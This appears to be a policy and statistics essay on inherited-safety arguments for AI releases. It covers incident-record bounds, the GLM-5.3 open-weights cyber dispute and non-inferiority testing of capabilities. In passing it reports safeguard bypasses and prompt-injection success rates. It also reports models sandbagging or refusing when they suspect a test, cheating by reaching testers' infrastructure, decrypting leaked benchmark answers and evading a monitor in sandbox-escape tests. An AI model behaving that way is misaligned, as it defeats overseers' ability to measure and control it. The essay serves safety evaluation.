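After six months without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate is 3/6, or 0.5 a month, so that record can't rule out an average of one catastrophe every two months, which would be unacceptable. The true rate may well be close to zero, but the developer needs other evidence, such as capability tests, to show that.

The upper bound on the catastrophe rate falls slowly as years pass without a catastrophe. It takes three such years to rule out a rate of one a year, and three hundred to rule out one a century. A developer relying on the record alone would need about thirty million years without a catastrophe to meet the yearly limit of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical safety case.

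Having many users does not lower the upper bound on the total rate of catastrophes. Suppose ten million people have used the model for six months without a catastrophe, which makes 60 million user-months. The upper bound on the rate per user is 3 divided by 60 million, or one catastrophe per 20 million user-months. Since ten million people are still using the model, the upper bound on the total is 10 million × 1/20 million = 0.5 a month, the same as before. The bound per user is useful when the number of users changes. If the new model will have twice as many users as the reference model, and each user carries the same risk, the bound for the new model is 1 a month.

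The 3/*T* figure is also too low unless harm appears at once and somebody connects it with the model. Suppose an attack takes four months from the first use of the model to the damage. Six months without observed harm then cover only the attacks that began in the first two, and the bound on how often attacks begin rises to 3/2 = 1.5 a month. If attacks did their damage at once but investigators traced only one in five to the model, the bound would be 3/(0.2 × 6) = 2.5 a month. A constant rate is also doubtful, since criminals need time to learn a new tool, so a record from the first few months may understate the later rate.

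A record without incidents is much better evidence about frequent harms than about rare ones. If critics had predicted two incidents a month, the chance of six months without one would be *e*^(−12), or about one in 160,000, and the developer could fairly say that the prediction was wrong. If they had predicted one incident every ten years, the chance would be 95%, and the record would be only weak evidence against their prediction.

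A model's safety record also depends on how the developer released it. If a hosted model has caused little apparent harm behind classifiers, account bans and monitoring, that is some evidence about how safe the model is with those safeguards, but very little evidence about what would happen if the developer published the weights.

### When nobody knows of any harm

If a developer monitors use, investigates suspicious accounts and finds no harm, that is evidence that the reference model was safe, even if the record is short. Merely not having heard of any harm is much weaker evidence, because harm could have happened without the developer's knowledge.

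Epoch's browser tests show how easily misuse can go undetected. The team described its work to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. It triggered no safeguards or refusals from any provider it used, including Z.ai, so those safeguards would not have flagged criminals who did the same. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer has no logs to search.

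There may also be little harm because attackers don't need the capability yet. Adrian Sanabria, who writes a newsletter for security defenders, saw evidence in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026) that attackers use AI for phishing messages and for cloning websites, but no increase yet in attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities. Sanabria's best guess was that criminals have no reason to look for new vulnerabilities because ones that are years old still work well. If AI became good enough to run a whole attack, Sanabria would expect criminals to adopt it quickly. On that account, recorded harm could stay low until defenders fixed the old vulnerabilities, and then rise without any change in the model.

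Joshua Saxe draws a more hopeful conclusion from a similar observation. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) notes that AI able to help with social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access, has been widely available for a few years and has not transformed attackers' operations. "The sky has not fallen," Saxe writes, and gives reasons why it might not: defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, which they can check with AI before release.

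Saxe's argument is better than just pointing to a lack of reported harm, because a reader can check whether the defenders' advantages are real and apply to the model in question. A few years is also much longer than most reference models have been in use. But Saxe's evidence concerns social engineering, and it may not apply to finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, where the newer models have improved most.

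### Rules that accept older models

A regulator can also end the chain by declaring that certain existing models are acceptable references. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, has a clause that accepts models marketed before the Code as possible reference models, and American regulators clear many medical devices by comparison with devices already on sale. Under such a rule, companies know where they stand and nobody has to reassess every old product. But the rule doesn't make a dangerous older model safe, or a new model that matches it. A developer can use the rule to show that its model meets the legal test, but it needs other evidence to show that the model is safe.

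### The dispute over GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a useful test of these anchors because people argued in public about what its record showed. The argument began before the model existed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to autonomously build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The company warned that similar capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states.

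Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the company itself warned of the model's cyber ability, gave early access only to selected security partners, and published the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had responded to the announcement by warning about open-weight models with near-state-of-the-art cyber skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an item in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, said that the launch lent credibility to both sides of the debate about open weights.

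Z.ai could not easily have argued that GLM-5.3 added no risk, because attackers could not already download a model as good at cyber tasks. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of cyber ability, and matched where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Z.ai argued from the model's benefits instead. According to Baptista and Chen's report on the launch, it said that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. Z.ai also said that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics answered that such safeguards become harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model.

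Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and published the results on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they granted that defenders can benefit too. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But CAISI, which has no such interest, had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier.

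None of this is evidence of actual harm, as Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has long defended open models, argued. Lambert's April post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had conceded that the danger to computer systems was far more tangible than earlier worries about open models, such as those about biology. But more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert even argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April, that a leak would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime without causing a sudden jump in risk, and that those who warned of unprecedented harm had made a falsifiable prediction that was set up to fail.

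A month without a disaster is stronger evidence against a warning that predicted frequent disasters than against one that predicted rare ones. If the warnings meant five disasters a month, starting immediately, the chance of a quiet first month was under 1%, and Lambert was right to count the month against them. If they meant one disaster a year, the chance was 92%, so the month was almost no evidence against them. Anthropic's April warning gave no rate or date, so it is hard to test. By the 3/*T* rule, one quiet month gives an upper bound of about three catastrophes a month.

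Then came a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October", including serious flaws in GitLab, a widely used software development platform. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote "I largely still stand by" the earlier piece, but admitted to being nervous about it and to not being a cyber expert. Lambert expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, now doubted that "fine" was the right word for it, and conceded that the first piece should have defined the word. Lambert also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had discussed a new era of instability reasonably.

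Unless people agree beforehand on what counts as a catastrophe, they can read the same autumn's field record as a disaster or as a system doing its job under strain. Lambert leaned towards the second reading and cited a report that incident responders were overstretched as a sign that the system was working. A rise in disclosures is also ambiguous, because defenders find and report vulnerabilities too, and a count of disclosures doesn't show which AI model, if any, helped to find them. Lambert also hesitated to read much into a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, since that industry has a long history of hacks.

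Epoch published its browser tests on the same day. In them, GLM-5.3 compromised every Firefox release from 17 September to 26 October using only information available when each one came out, which made it harder to believe that its abilities exist only on benchmarks. Lambert replied that an attacker with a working exploit still has several steps to complete before anyone suffers harm. Ament and colleagues did not claim otherwise, and said they were making no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence. The tests also helped defenders, since Epoch reported one of the vulnerabilities to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next Firefox release.

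Suppose another company now wants to release an open-weight model that is no more capable than GLM-5.3. By the end of October, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for a little over two months, so even if no catastrophes had occurred, the upper bound on their rate would have been about 1.4 a month. It was not clear that there had been none, and tests by Anthropic, CAISI and Epoch all found strong abilities. The company could still argue that its model adds no risk, because anyone can download GLM-5.3. But it could not argue that its model is safe because GLM-5.3 is, since nobody on either side of the dispute had shown that GLM-5.3 was safe.

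### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who receives an inherited-safety argument should follow the chain back until it reaches a model that somebody assessed without comparing it with another AI model. If there isn't one, the argument is incomplete however good the latest comparison is. If there is one, the reviewer should ask the developer for:

- The full assessment of that model, since summaries leave things out. The footnotes to GLM-5.3's benchmark results arrived with the weights and were missing from the announcement. They revealed, according to noze, that Z.ai had adjusted the time limit on one hacking test for each model's speed.
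- The date of the assessment, along with the elicitation methods and thresholds that the developer used. If either has changed much since, the developer should retest the reference model against the current threshold. If the result was "could not rule out", as with Opus 4, the developer can't use it to rule anything out for the new model.
- The safeguards in force during the assessment and the period of use, and whether the new model will have them. A quiet year behind strict monitoring is weak support for a release without it.
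- Incidents since release, including near misses, with the number of months and users they cover. The developer should state what it counted as an incident and how it looked for them. If the answer is that it knows of none, the reviewer needs to know what monitoring would have found one.

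## Testing that the new model is no more capable

Both forms of the argument need evidence that the new model does no better than the reference model in any dangerous domain. Most statistical tests that researchers run on language models check whether one model beats another, so the non-inferiority trial from medicine is a better fit. A company with a cheaper or more convenient drug runs one to show that its drug isn't worse than the standard treatment by more than a small amount fixed beforehand.

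In the comparative inability argument, "worse" means more dangerous. The developer has to show that any increase in the new model's capability over the reference model's is within the non-inferiority margin, the largest increase it decides in advance to treat as negligible.

### The procedure

1. **Pick the tests.** The developer needs tasks for each dangerous domain that the claim covers, hard enough that the reference model fails a good share of them. The tasks also have to be good proxies for real attacks, as in the template by Goemans and colleagues.
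2. **Treat both models equally.** Both get the same tools, time, computing budget and number of attempts, and the same effort at elicitation. Equal effort doesn't mean identical prompts, because a prompt that engineers tuned for the old model may handicap the new one.
3. **Fix the rules.** Before anyone sees a result, the developer writes down the margin, the confidence level, the number of tasks and how it will count refusals.
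4. **Run both models on the same tasks**, and keep the result for every task as well as the total.
5. **Calculate the difference and its upper bound.** The new model passes if the upper bound is below the margin.
6. **Report the interval**, the margin and the number of tasks alongside the two scores.

A developer could check the testing procedure with two more runs, comparing the reference model first with itself and then with a model that everyone agrees is stronger. If the first comparison shows a gap or the second doesn't, something is wrong with the tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method with similar checks. It compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and also includes cases with a known effect.

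### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Finding no statistically significant difference between the models doesn't show that they are equally capable, so developers still need the margin. A significance test assumes the models are equal and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. With few tasks, only a very large difference is surprising enough to reject the assumption. If scores are around 50% and testers give each model a separate set of 20 tasks, the new model has to score about 31 points higher for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 200 tasks each, it still has to score about 10 points higher.

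A developer that hopes to find no difference between the models does best with a small, sloppy test. Requiring the developer to show that any increase in capability is below a set margin reverses that incentive. A small test gives a wide confidence interval, which is likely to extend past the margin, and the new model then fails the test.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests ways of reducing bias when one AI model grades others. It sensibly advises reading a non-significant result from 400 paired items as "no evidence of effect at n=400" rather than "no effect".

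Very large tests have the opposite problem of detecting differences too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that with more than eleven thousand paired trials, even a trivial effect is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026) compares language models' performance on English and Korean puzzles. Its paired tests detected a gap between the languages for four models, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well inside the benchmark's 10-point margin.

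Few published claims of equality use a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, a version shrunk to run more cheaply, performs as well as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance or with published question-by-question results for the tasks it relied on. Five came with too little information to assess. Singh called the claims unsupported by the evidence offered, not false. They are about ordinary performance, where an error mostly costs money.

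### A worked example

Suppose a developer gives each model 200 hacking exercises. The reference model solves 50% and the new one 52%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores and *n* is the number of tasks per model, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) + 1.645 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*] = 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.05 ≈ 0.10

The data are consistent with the new model being up to 10 points better than the reference, so the developer hasn't met a 5-point margin. The developer hasn't shown that the new model is more capable either. The test is so small that a new model exactly as capable as the reference would pass it only about 26% of the time.

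*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the tightest margin its data support, about 10 points, instead of a pass or fail against a margin its authors chose. This figure is worth publishing in any case, because readers who require a stricter margin can use it too.

To find out how many tasks it needs, the developer assumes that the two models are equally able and decides how often it wants such a model to pass. For an 80% chance at a margin *m*, the formula is

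*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / *m*²

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of passing. With *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.05, *n* is about 1,240 tasks per model, six times as many as the developer ran.

The number falls if both models attempt the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both models and some are hard for both, and those say nothing about which model is better. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails carry information, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain. The developer can then replace 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the formula with *d*, the share of tasks on which the two models' results differ:

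*n* = *d* × (1.645 + 0.842)² / *m*²

| Margin | Tasks per model, separate task sets | Same tasks, results differ on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 310 | about 125 |
| 5 points | about 1,240 | about 495 |
| 2 points | about 7,730 | about 3,090 |
| 1 point | about 30,900 | about 12,400 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks.

In the example, suppose the two models attempted the same 200 exercises, and that only the new model solved 22 of them and only the reference model solved 18 others. The difference is still 2 points, but the upper bound falls from 10 points to about 7. The new model still fails.

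Singh measured the saving on 1,707 public pairs of results, each comparing a compressed model with its original on one benchmark. With a 2-point margin, pairing cut the required number of questions by a factor of 4.2 overall, and by 2.3 to 14.7 depending on the benchmark. A developer comparing two generations of a model should expect a smaller saving, because a new model disagrees with its predecessor more often than a compressed copy disagrees with its original. If the two models' successes were unrelated, pairing would save nothing.

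Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping tasks on which the models are unlikely to differ, which nearly halved one large benchmark while keeping most of the informative questions. A developer who has already fixed a margin then has to restate it for the shorter test. If both models always solve 100 of the 200 exercises, for example, dropping those 100 turns a 5-point difference into a 10-point one.

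The number of tasks needed also depends on the true gap between the models. If the new model is 10 points weaker than the reference, about 135 tasks per model are enough to meet a 5-point margin, even without pairing, so comparing a small model with a much stronger one takes few tasks. If the new model is 2 points better, which is still inside the margin, the developer needs about 3,430 tasks per model.

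All of these numbers depend on every task being an independent piece of evidence. Five exercises built around the same vulnerable program are closer to one piece of evidence than five. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error, the usual measure of the noise in a score, on a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage. It was three times larger when Miller accounted for questions sharing a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the 200 hacking exercises, the upper bound would be between 16 and 23 points instead of 10.

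Running each task several times makes the score less noisy. In Miller's simplified example, two attempts per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and the developer can reduce it only by writing more of them. Realistic tests of dangerous abilities are expensive to build, and many developers will have dozens of them rather than 1,240. With so few, a developer can still report a valid confidence interval, but it can't honestly claim a 5-point margin unless the new model is clearly weaker.

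### Setting the margin

A developer that chooses its equivalence margin after seeing the results can pick one wide enough for almost any model to pass. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fixed a margin of 5 points beforehand and tested several model set-ups on 635 rules. One using GPT-5.3-chat passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed a margin of 7 points to pass, and the best GPT-4.1 set-up would have needed 12, so choosing a margin of 12 afterwards would have let all three pass.

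*PRISM* (2026) chose its 7-point margin late, after a reviewer suggested it. The paper acknowledges that nobody had shown a 7-point difference to be negligible in practice, and it labels the result exploratory. A developer in the same position could also label its comparison exploratory, but then it shouldn't use that comparison to justify a release.

The margin should have a justification that doesn't depend on the test result. *NOLLI*, for example, took its 10 points from the tolerance already built into its difficulty levels. For dangerous capabilities, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises developers to define "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk against suitable base cases, and to leave a margin of safety for uncertainty. In the inherited-safety form of the argument, the margin can be no larger than the distance between the reference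 model's score and the capability threshold. If the reference model scores 30% and the threshold is 50%, a 5-point margin uses a quarter of that distance, and the other 15 points have to cover any capability the testers failed to elicit.

A small margin on a test can allow a large difference in real-world success. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, all of which must work, and a test measures the model's chance of completing a single step. At 80% per step, the whole attack succeeds 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time, and at 85% it succeeds about 20% of the time. A 5-point gain on the test nearly doubles the attack's success rate, so a developer that tests single steps needs a tighter margin than one that tests whole attacks.

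### Many tests at once

A thorough developer runs several tests in each domain, and this makes the rule for passing harder to write.

The simplest rule is that the new model must score no higher than the reference model on any test. The European Union's Code of Practice uses this rule with an allowance for negligible error. Without an allowance, an equally capable new model will almost always fail if there are many tests. Each model has about an even chance of scoring higher on any one test, so on ten independent tests the new model has about a one in a thousand chance (0.5¹⁰) of never scoring higher. If a developer reports such a result, either the new model is clearly weaker, the test results are correlated, or the developer chose the tests after seeing the results.

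Giving each test a margin helps, but the tests need to be larger. If an equally able model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten tests, it passes all ten only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. To raise that to 80% with a 5-point margin, the developer needs about 2,680 tasks per model on each test, if it gives each model a separate task set.

A wider margin reduces the number of tasks needed, but a new model can then pass despite a real gain in every domain. With a margin of 10 points, 1,900 tasks per model are enough for a new model that is truly 6 points better to pass a test 80% of the time.

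Developers should also make clear whether the tests support one joint claim or a separate claim each. If the new model has to meet the margin on all ten tests, the developer can test each at the usual 5% level, because adding tests only makes it harder to pass. If the developer wants to make a separate claim about each test, the chance that at least one claim is wrong grows with the number of claims, so each test needs a stricter level. *PRISM* made five such claims and tested each at 1%.

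Averaging the ten results reduces noise, but it can hide a large gain on one test. Suppose the new model scores 2 points lower than the reference on nine tests and 18 points higher on finding software vulnerabilities. The average change is zero. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from several benchmarks into one decision, for engineers who want to know whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it worse. A safety claim is different because a loss in one domain doesn't offset a gain in another. Averaging within a domain is fine if the tests measure much the same skill.

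General capability indexes combine many benchmarks into one score, which is useful as a first screen. If a new model scores well below the reference model, the developer has some reason to run lighter tests in each domain, and if it scores above, it probably needs a full assessment. Anthropic's lighter testing of Claude Sonnet 5 followed much the same reasoning. Small gaps on an index mean little, though. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

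Targeted training is a bigger worry because it could make a model much better at hacking while barely changing its score on a general index. Z.ai, for example, let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks. An index score can justify testing a model further, but a low score shouldn't clear it in any single domain.

Equal scores don't mean equal abilities either, even on one test. Of the 1,707 pairs of models that Singh studied, 145 had identical scores, and in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the example of the 200 exercises, the new model solved 22 that the reference model failed. Experts should check whether those 22 include a step that had been stopping attackers. The 22 should also be rerun, since the new model will have solved some of them by luck.

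### How the comparison goes wrong

The statistics only account for chance. Most of the ways a comparison can mislead come from how the testers ran it, and a larger test doesn't fix them.

| What goes wrong | Effect | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Testers elicit the reference model better than the new one | Flatters the new model | The new model's score keeps rising with more effort, while the reference model's has levelled off |
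| Testers elicit the new model better | Conservative, since the new model looks relatively stronger | The reference model's score is the one still rising |
| Both models score near the maximum | Hides any gain | Both solve nearly every task |
| Test answers have leaked | Helps whichever model saw them | That model does worse on freshly written tasks |
| The developer reuses an old score for the reference model | Could go either way | A new run of the reference model gives a different score |
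| A model holds back when it suspects a test | Hides the ability of the more suspicious model | Its score moves when testers add or remove signs of a test |

**Unequal elicitation.** Developers tend by default to elicit the reference model more fully than the new one, which is dangerous because it makes the new model look less capable than it is. Engineers have had months to learn what works with the reference model and build tools around it, and perhaps two weeks with the new one. Epoch AI's browser tests showed that a score can depend heavily on persistence, so a sensible rule is to keep working on each model until more effort stops raising its score, and to publish both curves of score against effort. Giving both models equal budgets is a poorer substitute, but easier to audit. Equal effort takes some discipline when a developer has to elicit a rival's model, and OpenAI did not manage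 it in its comparisons for gpt-oss.

A saturated benchmark can hide an increase in capability. If the reference model already scores 96%, the new one can't score more than 4 points higher, so it will meet a 5-point margin however capable it is. This is already a problem in cybersecurity. According to akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge on Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, on every trial. Testers can write harder tasks or measure something without a ceiling, such as the cost of each success, which Epoch measured for GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. A pass rate wouldn't reveal that a new model could carry out the same attacks at a twentieth of the cost, which would make it far more useful to criminals.

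Scores near zero are less of a concern. Two models that fail almost every task will also meet the margin, but if the testers elicited their capabilities well, the failures are direct evidence that neither model can do the tasks. The developer can then make an ordinary inability argument and may not need the comparison.

Leaked test answers can distort the comparison between the new model and the reference model. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to a web-search benchmark have spread online through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, so a model taking the test can find them in its search results. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers. Newer models usually have newer training data, so leaks will often inflate the new model's score. This error is conservative because it makes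 the new model look more capable than it is. But if only the reference model saw the answers, its inflated score could hide a real increase in capability.

A task that nobody can solve also makes two models' scores more similar, because both fail it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cyber test so that it was impossible to solve. The model taking it tried to cheat by running code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Successful cheating would have raised the model's score without showing that it had the skill being tested. Testers therefore have to read what both models did as well as count successes, and AISI warns that its cheating detector may miss some cases.

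Reusing the reference model's published score saves money and is probably the most common shortcut, but it's a bad one because scores can depend heavily on the scoring method. Singh found that changing the rule for picking the final answer out of a model's text moved its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 23% to 57%, even though the model and its text were the same. That 34-point difference is about seven times the 5-point margin.

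Kübler and colleagues note that the same model can give different answers depending on the hardware, the software and which other requests it is processing at the same time. For models that reason at length, they cite differences in accuracy of up to 9 points between set-ups that should have been equivalent. If the reference model is still available, the developer should run it again alongside the new one on the same set-up. If it is no longer available, the developer has lost its best evidence for the comparison.

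### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, can distort the comparison, and adding more tasks can't correct this. Suppose that with full effort the reference model would solve 50% of a set of hacking exercises and the new model 60%. If the new model recognises one exercise in five as a test of dangerous ability and refuses it, it scores 0.8 × 60% = 48%. It then looks 2 points weaker than the reference model, although it is 10 points more capable.

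There is some evidence that models do this. *Igor Ivanov's shortform* describes an experiment in which testers planted fake labels inside tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when a label marked the task as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, and its final answers rarely mentioned the label's influence. GPT-5 is an old model now, but this finding is the closest of these to what a capability comparison measures.

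Newer models notice far more often that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers its tests of models before release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

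These figures show that the models suspected a test. They don't show that the models held back on capability tasks, but they matter for checking whether they did. The obvious way to catch a model that fails on purpose is to read its reasoning, and AISI found that this is becoming less reliable. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also decide to fail without showing it in its written reasoning.

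Another AISI test shows how much a comparison can depend on how refusals are counted. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without alerting a monitor that watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. It succeeded in 45% of the rest, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the refusals as failures lowers its success rate to about 16%, and most of the increase disappears. A developer comparing abilities should exclude refusals for both models or, better, train both not to refuse, because an attacker may find a way past refusals.

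Reactions to a suspected test differ even between neighbouring versions of a model, so their effect does not reliably cancel out when the versions are compared. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. It therefore doubled the gap between the versions, from 23 points to 46. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it measured honesty rather than capability.

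Developers don't usually publish an estimate of the effect of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's audit found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no indication of the effect's size or direction. The rising trend weakens a comparative argument, since the newer model is more likely to be adjusting its behaviour. Using an open-weight Chinese model as the reference no longer avoids the problem. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to close to the American level within a few months.

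A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Giving it the correct objective and giving it an incorrect one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. A model's beliefs about a test's purpose may therefore affect its results more than its belief that it is being tested.

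So a developer has to measure the effect on both models rather than assume its direction. It can do this by running the same dangerous-capability tasks with their purpose stated, with a false purpose stated, and disguised as ordinary work. If a model's score barely changes across the three versions, awareness is probably not distorting it much. If the new model's score changes and the reference model's doesn't, the developer should compare the highest score it can get from each. The strongest check available is further training on the tasks, with refusals trained away, because a model that could already do the work should improve quickly.

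If none of this settles the matter, the comparison is inconclusive. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, early versions of Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that Apollo Research didn't think it could learn much about their alignment without substantial further experiments. A developer whose dangerous capability tests are inconclusive for the same reason can't use them to meet any margin, however good the scores look.

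## Checking differences other than capability

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public behind its strongest safeguards to date. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A capability test with the safeguards off would show no difference between the two, but that doesn't mean Mythos 5 is safe to sell to everyone just because Fable 5 is.

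The comparison tests therefore support only one premise of the inherited-safety form, and the premise that nothing else raises the risk needs its own evidence. The earlier formula for misuse, *N × p(c)*, can be extended to show why. Let *a* be the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the model's help despite its safeguards, and count only the successes that depend on that help:

expected successes = *N × a × p(c)*

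Two models with equal capability *c* can still differ in *N*, the number of attempts, and in *a*. The formula also leaves out harms that involve no attacker, such as a model ignoring its instructions or giving bad advice to someone in distress.

### Safeguards and the power to withdraw

A small drop in the quality of safeguards can raise risk a lot. If the reference model's safeguards stop 95% of attempts and the new model's stop 90%, the share of attempts that get through (*a*) doubles from 5% to 10%, which doubles the expected number of successes.

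The US government acted against Fable 5 over a weakness of this kind. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

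In its defense, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. That is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little. The evidence doesn't cover undiscovered bypasses, and Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it expected someone to eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

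Anthropic complied with the order by switching the models off. If it had published the weights, it could not have switched off copies that people had already downloaded, and *a* would have been close to 100% for any attacker who trained the models to stop refusing. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Secretary also confirmed the end of the controls.

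### Price and speed

A cheaper model gives an attacker more attempts for the same money. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists the model at $0.75 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $3.75 per million of output, against $2.00 and $10.00 for Claude Sonnet 5. The models score 56 and 55, respectively, on the same general capability index.

Suppose, for illustration, that Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash were equally good at some attack, and that each independent attempt succeeded 1% of the time. A budget that buys 100 attempts with Sonnet 5 buys about 267 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% with Sonnet 5 and 1 − 0.99²⁶⁷ ≈ 93% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google's introductory price doubles in January 2027, after which the same budget would buy about 133 attempts, and the chance would be 74%.

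A test that gives both models the same number of attempts can't detect the effect of a lower price, so the developer should also run the comparison with equal spending. The developer should also state the price at which the argument stops holding, because price can change faster than anything else about a model.

Speed matters when attackers are trying to act before defenders do. Once a software maker publishes a security fix, criminals can study it to attack people who haven't installed it yet. A model that builds the same exploit in an hour instead of two days leaves those people less time to install the fix. The hardware an open-weight model needs affects who can use it, much as price does, so the comparison should include an accessibility check like the one Thinking Machines made for Inkling.

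### New tools, new inputs and customisation

When a developer connects a model to a web browser or an email account, the model reads text from strangers, some of which may contain hidden instructions. This attack is called prompt injection. Anthropic (2026) tested the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 on a benchmark of such attacks, without the extra protections in its products. Attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time when the model was coding, 4.0% when it was using software tools, and 24.4% when it was operating a computer through the screen. A developer that tested only coding would have missed nearly all of the risk of adding computer control.

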